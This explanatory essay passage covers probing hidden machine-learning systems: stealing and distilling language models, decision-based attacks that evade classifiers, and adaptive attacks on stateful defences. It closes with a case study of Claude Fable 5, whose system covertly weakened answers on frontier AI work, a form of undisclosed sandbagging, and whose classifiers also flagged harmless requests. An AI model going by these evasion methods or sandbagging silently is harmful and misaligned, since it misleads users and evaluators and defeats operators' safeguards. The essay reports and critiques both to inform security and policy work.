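| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that the widths were right and asked Carlini and colleagues not to publish those of the GPT-3.5 models. For these models, they only estimated the cost of copying the last layer. They see no immediate practical use for a stolen last layer and no obvious way to continue to the layers beneath it. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) gives an algorithm for copying an entire model, but it makes the simplifying assumption that the probabilities of what follows any piece of text can be calculated by combining those for a limited set of other texts.

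OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces after hearing of the attack, to block it or make it more expensive. The paper suggests defences such as removing users' control over token likelihoods, refusing requests that combine this control with probabilities, and adding noise to the output. Hiding the probabilities alone wouldn't have been enough, because the paper's best method without them still worked, though it needed 3.7 queries for each token's score instead of 0.25, about 15 times as many. Some of these restrictions also affect honest users, such as auditors who use the probabilities to measure how confident a model is in its answers.

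### Distillation

A competitor probably cares less about a model's parameters than about its abilities, and may be able to copy those abilities from the model's ordinary text output. This is done by distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. The method is the same as in the substitute attack, but here the copy is the end product.

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, showed how little data this can take. They trained an openly available Alibaba model on 1,000 questions, along with the reasoning and answers that one of Google's Gemini models produced for them. The training took 26 minutes on 16 specialised chips, and the resulting model beat an early OpenAI reasoning model on competition mathematics. However, Alibaba's model was already very capable, so the examples probably brought out existing abilities as much as they added new ones. OpenAI had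 by then decided to show users only summaries of its models' reasoning, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

It is hard to prove that one company has distilled another's models. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had distilled its models. DeepSeek's researchers later denied having trained their reasoning model on OpenAI's outputs, but acknowledged that the web pages in its training data included text generated by OpenAI's models. Similar answers alone couldn't settle the matter, since they would be expected from either distillation or training on those web pages.

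The operator's own logs are better evidence, though outsiders can't check them. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which may not look unusual for a busy customer. Even when a company hides its model's parameters, it still sells the model's answers, and 16 million answers contain a great deal of information.

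### The dispute over COMPAS

Auditors have also tried to reconstruct hidden models, often without being able to query them. COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores defendants on their risk of committing another crime. For the ProPublica investigation *Machine Bias*, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who was charged with a new crime within two years. Among those who weren't, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants.

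That comparison requires only the scores and a record of what happened later, not the formula. ProPublica also found a link between race and higher scores after allowing for age, criminal history and sex, but this result depends on how the analysis allows for each factor. ProPublica sorted people into three age bands. Suppose a score ignores race and falls from 6 at age 26 to 4 at age 44, both in the same band. If the Black defendants in that band are mostly near 26 and the white defendants mostly near 44, a gap of almost two points will appear to be an effect of race.

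In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (2020), Rudin, Wang and Coker plotted COMPAS recidivism scores against age. They found that the lowest scores at each age followed a curve, although the company that sold COMPAS had described the effect of age as a straight line. After subtracting the curve, they concluded that COMPAS didn't necessarily depend on race except through age and criminal history.

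The word "necessarily" matters because Rudin and colleagues were also guessing at the formula, and the public records lacked most of the answers to the 137-question COMPAS questionnaire. They found people with long criminal records and low scores, but couldn't tell whether data-entry errors or unseen answers explained them. Their argument weakens ProPublica's second result but doesn't refute the difference in error rates, though they point out that a model based on age alone would produce a similar difference. If they had been able to submit invented defendants, they could have changed only the age and settled the dispute over the shape of the curve.

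### How long the secrets lasted

Recovering a secret can take very little time once somebody starts. Tramèr and colleagues needed 149 seconds to copy an Amazon model that predicted people's incomes. Liang and colleagues decoded Chrome's hashed features in about a dozen hours, though finding them took longer. Apple announced its photo-checking plan on 5 August 2021, and the method for rebuilding NeuralHash was public on 18 August.

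A secret can also last for years because nobody has looked. NeuralHash had been on people's phones since December 2020, but the developer who extracted it did so only after the announcement gave people a reason to care. Nobody confirmed the widths of ada and babbage for more than three years, though finding them then cost a few dollars. Finlayson and colleagues discovered the same weakness independently at about the same time. The record shows when researchers reported the Proofpoint leak, but not whether a spammer had already used it.

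Replacing a model doesn't always restore its secrecy. In 2023, seven years after the first extraction, Miao and colleagues found that the old method of evading Chrome's rule-based filter still worked. OpenAI and Google had more control over their language models because they could change the interface for every user at once.

The secrecy of COMPAS has lasted the longest. The first version of Rudin and colleagues' reply came two and a half years after ProPublica's article, and both teams had to work from records of defendants whom others had chosen to score.

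## What a yes-or-no answer reveals about a hidden threshold

Few operators disclose their scores, so outsiders usually see only what the system does. Many systems act when a score exceeds a threshold. Suppose an online lender instantly answers every loan request. A model scores the risk that the applicant won't repay, and the lender refuses the loan if the score is above 0.3. The applicant learns whether the lender approved her loan, but not her score, the threshold or how far apart they were, so a refusal at 0.31 looks the same to her as one at 0.95.

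### Halving the interval

She can still find out a lot if the lender lets her ask again. Her risk score presumably rises with the amount she asks for. The lender has refused her $10,000 and would probably approve a few dollars, so the answer must change somewhere in between. She asks for $5,000 and gets it. She then tries $7,500 (refused) and $6,250 (approved), so her limit is between $6,250 and $7,500. Each answer halves the range. After ten requests the range is $10,000/2¹⁰, or about $9.77, so she knows the largest loan she can get to within $10. Ten more requests would narrow the range to about a cent.

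This search finds the amount at which her score crosses the threshold, but not the threshold itself, because doubling both the scores and the threshold would leave every answer the same. An applicant with a different income would have a different limit, so her result wouldn't help him much. This may not matter to an attacker, since a spammer whose message passes doesn't need to know its score.

The search works only if the score rises steadily along the path. If the model treated round sums as suspicious, the lender might refuse $5,000 and approve $5,010, and the applicant would wrongly conclude that everything above $5,000 was out of reach. The search also requires the same request to get the same answer each time, which is why some operators randomise their thresholds. If the lender counts recent applications as a sign of financial trouble, the tenth request gets a higher score than it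 would have got as the first.

### From one number to a whole image

The applicant varied one number, but an attacker can change any of the 150,528 numbers in a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels. Halving can still find where the answer changes along a single path, such as a gradual blend from a picture that a filter allows to one that it blocks. However, the picture at that point may be a visible mixture of the two. The attacker wants one that passes and still looks almost the same as the blocked picture, so the direction of the path matters as well as the crossing point.

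Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, showed that decisions alone are enough to find such a picture. Their method starts with any image that gets the answer the attacker wants, even random noise, and makes small random changes to it. It keeps a change only if the answer stays the same and the image gets closer to the original. The image moves along the boundary between the two answers until it is hard to tell from the original. The final images differed from the originals about as little as those made by attacks with full access to the model. Brendel and colleagues also used the method on two of Clarifai's commercial models, which recognise brands and celebrities.

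A random walk like this takes many queries. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) gets more information from the answers by combining them. Close to the boundary, roughly half of all small random changes pass. If the changes that pass tend to brighten one corner of the picture and those that fail tend to darken it, brightening that corner probably helps. Averaging over many changes gives an estimate of the gradient's direction, even though the system never shows a score. According to Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, the original boundary walk needed over 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably, and later methods needed between a tenth and a thousandth as many.

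An attacker who sees only labels can build a substitute for the missing score. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues added random noise to an image many times and measured what share of the noisy copies got the answer they wanted. If that share rises from 12 in 100 to 35 in 100 after a change to the image, the change has brought the image closer to the goal.

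These results weaken the case for hiding a detector's scores, a defence suggested by a research team that had evaded malware detectors by watching those scores. *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (Dang, Huang and Chang, 2017) tested this defence on two detectors of malicious PDF files, using 500 malicious samples and only accept-or-reject answers. Random changes to a malicious file eventually stop it from working and eventually get it accepted. If the detector accepts the file before the file stops working, the attack succeeds. Otherwise, the number of changes between the two events shows how close the attempt came, and Dang and colleagues used that number to guide their search for files that evade detection.

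They evaded both detectors with all 500 samples and did better than the earlier method that used scores. They explain that a detector's score is a poor guide if the detector can be fooled, while their own measure also reflected whether the file still worked. When they made one detector's threshold stricter and allowed at most 2,500 queries, they still succeeded with 62% of the samples, against 8% for plain random search. The stricter threshold would also have rejected more harmless files. Hiding scores does more to hinder copying a model than evading it, as the results of Tramèr and colleagues showed.

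### What a blocked query costs

All of these methods treat a blocked query as just another piece of data. On a platform such as Facebook, a blocked picture can count against the account that posted it, while a harmless one costs almost nothing. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, proposed measuring an attack's cost as

cost = (all queries × base cost) + (blocked queries × extra cost of a block).

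The title refers to a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking, when you have only a few eggs. Halving the range of possible floors with each drop takes the fewest drops, but about half of them break an egg. With only one egg, you have to start at the bottom and go up one floor at a time.

The loan applicant could do the same by asking for $10, then $20, and so on until the lender refused. Or she could compromise by going up in steps of $320 until the first refusal, then searching the last gap in steps of $10. The table shows how many approved requests each plan is equivalent to, on average, if her limit is equally likely to be anywhere up to $10,000.

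| Plan | Requests | Refusals | Cost if a refusal adds 1 | Cost if it adds 100 | Cost if it adds 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | 10 | 5 | 15 | 510 | 5,010 |
| Large steps, then small | 32 | 2 | 34 | 232 | 2,032 |
| Small steps only | 500 | 1 | 501 | 600 | 1,500 |

Each plan is the most efficient in one of the three cases. Halving yields ten bits of information with five refusals, while small steps yield the same ten bits with one refusal.

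Debenedetti and colleagues found that existing attacks on images were often blocked. In their tests, 84% of the queries in Brendel and colleagues' method were blocked. HopSkipJumpAttack typically used 1,752 queries, of which 953 were blocked. They then redesigned several attacks to approach the boundary from the permitted side. In a test on 200 pictures against a commercial detector of sexual images, this reduced the typical number of blocks from 172 to 79, while total queries rose from 225 to 311. The changes to the pictures were noticeable, but the content remained recognisable.

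The researchers used Facebook's published 2023 rules to estimate what this would mean on a real platform. An account got a one-day restriction after seven violations and a 30-day restriction after ten, yet a user could put 1,000 photos in an album. They concluded that a blocked picture counts against an attacker 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a permitted one. At seven blocks per account, the redesigned attack would need about 12 accounts per picture instead of 25. That is still a lot for one picture, and the calculation assumes that Facebook's other layers wouldn't detect anything.

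Some attacks can avoid blocks only by sending many more permitted queries. HopSkipJumpAttack learns mostly by testing points on both sides of the boundary, so about half of those tests are bound to be blocked. The least conspicuous version that Debenedetti and colleagues made triggered about a third fewer blocks but needed over 1,400 times as many permitted queries. By their figures, an attacker would send more than a million extra harmless pictures to avoid roughly 340 blocks. They accept that such attacks may not be worthwhile against real systems. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) presents a method that can be adjusted for how much worse a block is than a permitted query, and reports better results than attacks that only try to minimise blocks. An attacker would still have to guess how much worse a block is, since platforms reveal little about how they respond to suspicious accounts.

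Eykholt and colleagues argue that even a few hundred blocked queries are plenty to alert a defender. This seems right for a single account, but is less clear when the blocks are spread over many accounts that the operator can't link.

### Systems that remember earlier queries

An operator can also look for signs that someone is searching for the threshold. Ten loan requests that close in on one figure look odd together, even though each is ordinary by itself. The small monitor that Eykholt and colleagues tested worked this way. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) had proposed the approach earlier, with a separate history for each user. "Stateful" means that the system keeps a record of earlier requests.

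In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) made this fast enough for services with millions of queries. Their system hashes many overlapping strips of each image and keeps 50 of the hashes as a fingerprint. If a new image shares enough hashes with an earlier one, the system treats it as part of an attack. This works because honest users rarely send two nearly identical pictures, while an attacker making small changes sends them almost constantly. Blacklight detected most of the attacks tested after two to six queries. The boundary walk took up to about 40 queries to detect because it starts from an unrelated image.

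Li and colleagues chose to reject suspicious queries rather than ban the accounts that sent them. An honest user who triggers a false alarm then loses one answer instead of an account, and an attacker gains nothing by switching accounts, because fingerprints from all users go into one store. None of the attacks succeeded when the system rejected suspicious queries.

Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, showed that this protection depended on attackers not adapting. A memory-based defence has its own threshold for how similar two queries may be, and each rejection is a yes-or-no answer about that threshold. An attacker can use the first few rejections to estimate it and then keep later queries just far enough apart. Feng and colleagues tested four such defences, including Blacklight, and at least one attack succeeded against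 each in 99% or more of trials. One attack on small images took about 1,500 queries against Blacklight, compared with about 900 against an undefended model. At the prices of commercial image services, the difference is less than a dollar. Defences that kept a separate memory for each account and banned offenders were also weak, because attackers with between 2 and 21 accounts could finish before every account was banned.

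When Feng and colleagues made Blacklight's similarity check stricter, every adapted attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time, and the share of ordinary images wrongly rejected rose from 0.2% to 0.9%. On a service with a million honest queries a day, that would mean 9,000 wrongful rejections instead of 2,000. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, proved upper limits on how many attack queries such defences can detect for a given rate of false alarms. Designers had previously chosen their settings mainly by trial and error.

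An auditor's matched tests, which could already trip Facebook's defences against bots, could set off these alarms too, since two applications that differ only in a postcode look like probing. An attacker who gets rejected can vary the query until it passes, but an auditor who varies the applications too much no longer has a matched pair. (Account bans, which also stop researchers, are a separate difficulty.)

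### Honest applicants who have to guess

Most people who face a hidden threshold are trying to improve their chances, not attack the system. They rely on online advice and what they hear happened to friends. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies a lender that prepares for applicants to adjust their details but keeps its rule secret. It defines the price of opacity as the lender's error rate when applicants respond to their own guess at the rule, minus its error rate when they respond to the actual rule.

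Say a lender wants to approve people whose finances merit at least 600 points. Anyone can gain up to 50 points through tricks that don't make them more likely to repay, such as opening extra credit cards. The lender therefore sets its threshold at 650. If it publishes this number, everyone who merits 600 or more can reach 650 and nobody below 600 can, so the lender makes no mistakes.

Now suppose the threshold is secret and applicants believe it is 620. Those with 600 to 619 points raise their total to 620 and stop. Those with 620 to 649 think they are safe and do nothing. The lender refuses all of them, though every one of them deserved a loan. A 30-point error in the guess has affected everyone in a 50-point band. If a tenth of all applicants are in that band, the price of opacity is ten percentage points. A guess of 670 would do less damage. Applicants with 620 to 649 points would raise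 their total to 670, more than they need, and get their loans. Those with 600 to 619 would think the threshold was out of reach and give up.

In this model, secrecy can only change an applicant's result from approved to refused. That can still benefit the lender if the published rule would have approved some people who don't repay, so the price of opacity can be negative, and Ghalme and colleagues constructed a case where it is. But if the published rule is wrong about 3% of applicants and secrecy changes the result for 10%, at most 3 points of the 10 can be corrections. The other 7 or more are new mistakes, so the price of opacity is at least 4 points. In general, the price must be positive when secrecy changes the results of more than twice as many people as the published rule gets wrong.

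They also ran the model on 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, an American lending site that once included a social network. Simulated applicants learned the rule from other people's results. The price of opacity was about nine percentage points when applicants saw few examples. It fell as they saw more, but was still about four points when each had seen 4,096, far more than any real borrower could collect from friends.

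Applicants with more contacts could guess the secret rule more accurately. Under that rule, the lender refused about half of the creditworthy applicants who had seen few examples and would have got a loan under a published rule. One simulated user would have got a loan if she had left her details alone. But the lender had refused all but one of her contacts, so she misjudged the rule, changed her details and was refused. Another could have qualified with reasonable effort, but had few contacts and wrongly thought it would take too much.

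The study has two weaknesses as an argument for openness. It judged each loan decision against the site's own credit grade, not against whether the borrower repaid. More importantly, the lender had raised its threshold because it assumed applicants knew the rule. A lender that kept its rule secret and didn't raise the threshold might do well if few applicants tried to game it. However, the published rule did about as well as an ordinary rule did when nobody gamed it, so the lender in this experiment had little to gain from secrecy.

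### Fairness at a threshold nobody can see

An auditor who sees only yes-or-no decisions can measure only the combined effect of the model and the threshold. Suppose a fraud detector scores 100 people in each of two groups, and the auditor compares how many it flags in each. The table shows the result at two thresholds.

| Threshold | Flagged in group A | Flagged in group B | Flag rate, B ÷ A | Rate of people not flagged, A ÷ B |
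|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| 0.7 | 40 | 36 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

At a threshold of 0.9, the system flags group B half as often as group A, which looks seriously unequal. At 0.7, it flags group B 90% as often, and the groups look almost equal, even though the model and the people are the same. Group A has more people with very high scores, but group B has more between 0.7 and 0.9, so the lower threshold brings the totals closer. At 0.7 the system also flags 46 more people, some of them presumably innocent, so the ratio alone can't show which threshold is better.

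The choice of outcome matters too. American employment regulators treat it as a warning sign if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of another's. Applied to the people who were left alone, that test raises no alarm at either threshold. Applied to the flags, it raises one at 0.9 but not at 0.7. (With only 100 people per group, chance could also account for much of the difference.)

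A threshold that moves during an audit can reverse the result. Suppose the auditor tests group A in January, when the threshold is 0.9, and group B in March, when it is 0.7, and the system flags 20 cases from group A and 36 from group B. Group B seems to be flagged nearly twice as often, although the system flags group A more often at both thresholds. Testing both groups at the same time prevents this mistake, but the auditor still learns about only one threshold.

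In January 2025, Meta announced in *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes* that its systems would need much higher confidence that a post broke the rules before removing it. It gave no figures for the old or new thresholds. At the same time, it relaxed some of its rules and began relying on user reports instead of automatic searches to find less serious violations. If a researcher then found that removals had fallen by half in one dialect but hardly changed in another, the thresholds, the rules and users' reporting habits could each explain the difference. A higher threshold would also make it easier for a spammer to probe the system, because fewer test posts would lead to a penalty.

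Turnitin, which sells software for checking students' work, hides part of its scale for a more defensible reason. Its AI-writing detector estimates what percentage of a document a chatbot wrote. Since 2024 it has shown an asterisk instead of any result from 1% to 19%, because false positives are more common in that range. This protects students whose teachers might make too much of a score of 8%. But if essays by native English speakers typically scored 3% and essays by other students 17%, a university that checked the displayed results would see asterisks for both groups. If a small update to the detector then added four points to every score, many essays in the second group would score above 20%, and the existing disparity would look new.

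## Silent, delayed and deliberately weakened responses

Anyone searching for a threshold needs to see how the system responds. An attacker who is notified that a post was blocked knows the attempt failed and can adjust the next one. An operator that has detected someone may therefore prefer a silent intervention, which means restricting or changing the person's content, account or answers without telling them. An attacker might then spend weeks on a method that no longer works, but someone who has done nothing wrong could also spend weeks unaware of the intervention.

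### How operators hide a detection

The mildest of these responses hides only the reason for a refusal. Stripe, which processes card payments for online shops, sends the shop a code for each payment that fails. In its documentation, Stripe tells shops to show the customer the same message as for a generic decline if the code means the card was reported stolen or Stripe suspects fraud. A thief testing stolen card numbers then can't tell which ones the owners have reported. An honest customer gets the same vague message, usually with advice to contact the bank, but the bank may have no explanation if Stripe's own fraud model made the decision. The customer can still complain to the shop, which can see the code.

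Games companies often ban cheaters in waves, days or weeks after detecting them. Gabe Newell, the head of Valve, described one case on Reddit in February 2014. Valve's software had looked for signs of certain paid cheats and marked the 570 players it caught for a future ban. The check worked for 13 days, which Newell called fairly typical, before the cheat sellers got around it.

Delay slows the search for a detector's limits. If each answer takes three weeks, a binary search that needs ten answers takes thirty weeks. Because a ban wave catches users of several cheat versions together, the seller also has more trouble working out what gave each version away. A seller with enough accounts can avoid much of the wait by testing many versions in parallel. Honest players have to put up with the cheaters until the wave arrives.

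A platform can also hide a person's posts from everyone else while the person continues to see them as normal, which users call shadowbanning. Reddit used to do this to ordinary rule-breakers as well as spammers. In November 2015 it introduced suspensions that notify the user, and announced that these would replace shadowbans for "the vast majority of real humans". It makes sense to keep the hidden version for bots, since a bot has no use for an explanation. However, Reddit first has to decide which accounts are bots, and the people it gets wrong are the ones who most need to be told. (On Twitter, outsiders have run tests to find restrictions of this kind.)

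Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from unwanted traffic, introduced a tool called AI Labyrinth in March 2025. When it detects a bot copying a site without permission, it can lead the bot into a series of AI-generated decoy pages instead of blocking it. Cloudflare explained that blocking can "alert the attacker that you are on to them", after which the attacker changes methods. The links are invisible to human visitors, so following several of them is further evidence that the visitor is a bot. To avoid spreading misinformation, Cloudflare filled the decoys with real scientific facts unrelated to the site. An auditor who uses a crawler to collect a shop's prices could still collect these irrelevant facts instead.

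In Call of Duty, Activision lets some detected cheaters keep playing but reduces the damage their shots do. The company described this in 2022 and said it used the extra time to collect information about the cheater's system. All of these operators publicly disclosed their methods in general terms but did not tell the affected person at the time. Anthropic did much the same in June 2026 and drew a far worse reaction.

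### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its most capable public model so far, on 9 June 2026. Only a small group of vetted partners received Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards removed. In its launch post, Anthropic said Fable would hand requests over to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, if they involved cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or attempts at distillation. It promised to tell users each time. It reported that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a handover, and admitted that it had tuned the safeguards cautiously and that they would catch some harmless requests.

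The launch post left out a fourth subject, which appeared only in the system card, a 319-page document about the model's safety and abilities. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about language models, quoted the passage on 10 June. It concerned "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced large language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing the chips they run on. Fable would answer such requests itself, but Anthropic would limit how effective the answers were without telling the user. The methods listed were prompt modification, steering vectors and parameter-efficient fine-tuning. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quoted the end of the passage, which said that Claude would "still respond helpfully". A user would therefore have received a cooperative answer that was worse than Fable could have given.

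Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Within those organisations, the share of requests affected could have been much higher. If together they sent 0.1% of all traffic, about 30% of their requests would have got weakened answers. If they were heavy users who sent 1% of all traffic, about 3% would have.

The company gave two reasons for the restriction, according to the longer extract in *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, an Interconnects essay by the researcher Nathan Lambert. First, it worried about helping other developers build systems as risky as its own without comparable safeguards, though it was unsure how severe this danger was. Second, its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and a technical restriction would work even against people who ignored the terms.

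Researchers began to object within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) includes several of their objections. Lambert, who builds open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models for his work in an underhand way. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own AI research while weakening it for everyone else, increasing the imbalance of power. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, thought the policy would strengthen the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead an Anthropic project on automating science, worried about the effect on AI research into diseases.

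These objections mix two complaints. One is that Anthropic withheld abilities from AI researchers, and the other is that it hid this from them. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong the day after the release, separates the two. Howard's point would apply equally to an open refusal, but Lambert considered the visible filters for cybersecurity and biology to be within Anthropic's rights and asked why AI research didn't get a visible filter too.

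The hidden version also conflicted with Anthropic's published principles for its models. *Notes on Inference Integrity*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, cites Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. Under the constitution, Claude should either help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short, "rather than deceptively sandbagging its response" (deliberately performing below its ability). Anthropic had trained the model to follow this principle and then added a system around it that did the opposite. Someone who studied only the training or only the constitution would have misjudged how the product behaved.

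### The reversal

By 11 June, Anthropic had dropped the hidden version. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced that day, the company said it had originally hidden the safeguards because visible ones can be probed and so take time to make robust. It said invisible ones could be targeted more narrowly, which allowed it to release the model quickly with very few false positives. Anthropic called this choice "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. It also told Goldman that users might now experience more false positives while it refined the classifiers, the separate models that decide which requests to flag.

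The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records the replacement under the same date. In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged request about frontier model development now goes to Opus 4.8, and the user sees which model answered. Developers who connect their own software to Claude get a refusal with a stated category, unless they have set up a handover. Anthropic still says the classifiers target only a narrow kind of work and should not affect the vast majority of AI research. But it also says it prioritized robustness and coverage to launch sooner, and that precision still needs work.

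Anthropic also removed the original passage from the card. Most of what remains is in a section on the model's welfare, which describes the first version as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". According to that section, early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in the model, but the launched version did not increase distress. Making a model slightly worse at one kind of work without leaving signs may be harder than it sounds. The section's title calls the restrictions "competitive use safeguards", which gives some support to Lambert's complaint that they seemed far more about Anthropic's competitive position than about safety.

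### Why a hidden safeguard can be narrower

Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 1 for how much they resemble frontier model development. Out of a million requests, 300 score above 0.9, most of them real violations, and another 5,000 score between 0.6 and 0.9, nearly all of them innocent. An operator that responds silently can set its threshold at 0.9 and affect only 300 requests. If it shows a notice, violators can reword their requests until the notice disappears, and many will end up at 0.85 or so with their questions largely intact. To catch them, the operator has to lower the threshold to 0.6, which affects 5,300 requests and shows the notice mostly to people who have done nothing wrong.

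The essay on LessWrong mentions an existing attack called boundary-point jailbreaking, which comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. (A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent.) The attacker improves their attempts by checking whether Anthropic's classifiers flag them. Without the flag, the attacker would have to judge whether an answer about training software is slightly worse than it might have been, which is slow and unreliable.

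An honest user can use a visible notice in the same way. One person commented under the essay that Fable had flagged an ordinary debugging question as a cybersecurity violation and handed it to Opus 4.8, which didn't understand it. The person opened a new conversation, explained what had happened, and got a good answer from Fable. Anthropic would presumably welcome that result, but someone with worse intentions could also have opened a new conversation and given a different explanation.

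Commenters disagreed about how much the hidden version would have hindered the opponents Anthropic was most worried about. One predicted that a well-funded foreign developer would need a few hours to learn the pattern, and would then treat a weakened answer like a refusal. Another replied that a developer who had never seen Fable's full ability in this area would have nothing to compare the answers with. Both have a point, but the first argument seems stronger for large companies, which can run the code Fable writes and measure how fast it trains a model, or compare it with the work of their own engineers and other AI models. A student who asks for advice on the same problem can't do much of this. Even so, a developer that recognises the weakening still doesn't have the full answer, and without a notice it would find it harder to learn how to avoid the safeguard.

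The essay also raises a problem for Anthropic's reasoning. If hidden safeguards resist attack better, why did the company use visible ones for cyberattacks and biological weapons, where a successful attack would do more harm? One possible reason is that a weakened response could still give partial help with a weapon, and even that may be too much. Hidden errors in biology could also hurt honest users, such as someone who relies on Fable to interpret medical results. Speed seems to have mattered too, since Anthropic already had visible classifiers in those areas and said it chose the hidden version so that it could launch quickly.

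### Measuring a weakened model unawares

Suppose an outside evaluator had tested the original Fable on 100 tasks in building training systems, and that at full strength it would have solved 70. If the hidden safeguard had acted on 40 of the tasks and halved the success rate there, Fable would have solved 14 of those 40 and 42 of the other 60, or 56 in total. A less able model with no safeguard could also score 56. With no sign that the safeguard had acted, the evaluator would have published 56 as a measure of what Fable can do.

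The figure of 56 would be correct for what customers get, but badly wrong as an estimate of how much the underlying model could speed up AI development inside Anthropic, where staff use Mythos 5. People worried about the pace of AI progress care about that estimate, and the weakening would have distorted it in the area they most want to measure.

The visible handovers also caused evaluators a lot of trouble, but they could deal with it. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes how two of them did so. Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, found that Opus 4.8 had answered about 8% of the tasks in its main index, and it included those answers in a blended score. Vals AI, another tester, published two sets of scores. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable scored 93.18% and ranked second with Opus's answers included, but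 scored 55.56% and ranked 94th when refusals counted as failures. Opus had therefore supplied the correct answers to more than a third of the questions. Across the whole Vals index the two methods differed by only 0.22 percentage points, so the problem would barely have shown in the overall score.

Agents' Last Exam, a test made up of long practical tasks, could separate the work of the two models. Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, while the pass rate was 17.6% on those where Opus took over. Some of this gap may be due to the tasks themselves, since the safeguards reacted mostly to science questions, which could be harder than the rest. The answers didn't show the handovers, so the testers had to look for entries in the software's logs. If Anthropic had used the hidden method in these areas, the logs would have contained no such entries.

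Anthropic can run the same test with and without the safeguards. On Terminal-Bench, a set of programming tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88% and Fable, the safeguarded product, scored 84.3%, with Opus taking over in 20.9% of Fable's attempts. An outsider without access to Mythos can measure only the safeguarded product, and The Batch notes that this product can change because Anthropic can adjust its classifiers at any time.

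Forethought worries more about interventions that a company never discloses. An operator could make a model less honest on a sensitive subject, or more favourable to one government, for a small group of users or even one person. It could also switch the change on and off quickly, so this would be far easier to hide than a change to the model's training. Forethought suggests that AI companies pledge not to use undisclosed interventions, or extend documents such as Claude's constitution to cover the whole system, not only the model. Employees could then reasonably blow the whistle on a violation. But outsiders could not check whether a company was keeping its pledge, and Forethought accepts that third parties should eventually verify it.

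### The complaints that never arrive

A customer whose card fails knows that the payment didn't go through, but an AI researcher who got a weakened answer from the original Fable would not have known there was anything to complain about. After Anthropic made the safeguard visible, one user commented under the LessWrong essay that Opus 4.8 had taken over while they were checking the mathematics in a published paper. They said the work was so good that they wouldn't have noticed the switch if they hadn't been told. That is reassuring about Opus, but it also suggests that an experienced user can miss a change of model.

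Secretly weakened answers can also harm people who never receive one. The essay's author asked friends who work on AI safety whether their research would trigger the hidden safeguard. Almost none of them could tell, so they were reluctant to use Fable at all. Once a company announces that it secretly weakens some answers, every disappointing answer looks suspicious. Suppose 2% of Fable's ordinary answers disappoint for the usual reasons, such as a misunderstood question. A million requests would then produce about 20,000 disappointing answers, compared with 300 weakened ones at Anthropic's estimated rate. If everyone who received either kind accused Anthropic of sabotage, fewer than 2 in 100 would be right. The proportion would be higher among people who build training systems, but even they couldn't tell which of their bad answers to report.

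Silent responses also harm the operator, because complaints are one way it finds its mistakes. Suppose a classifier flags 10,000 requests and is wrong about 1,000 of them. If users see a notice and one in twenty of those wrongly flagged complains, the operator gets 50 reports, each from somebody who knows what the request was for. If users see no notice, the operator gets no reports, just as it would if the classifier made no mistakes. The LessWrong essay argues that complaints about earlier Claude models, which refused too many harmless requests, helped Anthropic improve them. It also warns that a hidden safeguard could gradually cover more subjects without anyone outside noticing.

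Anthropic's claim of "very few false positives" is hard to assess for the same reason. If the safeguard affected 0.03% of traffic, false positives couldn't exceed that share even if every flag was a mistake. It would be more useful to know what share of the flagged requests were flagged by mistake, but users could have helped measure that only if they had known about the flags.

Anthropic can also look for false positives without relying on complaints. It keeps all Fable traffic for 30 days and says the records will help it find them. Its staff can review flagged requests and judge which ones the classifier got wrong. But a student's question about training software may look the same as a competitor's, and the student is the person best placed to explain the difference.

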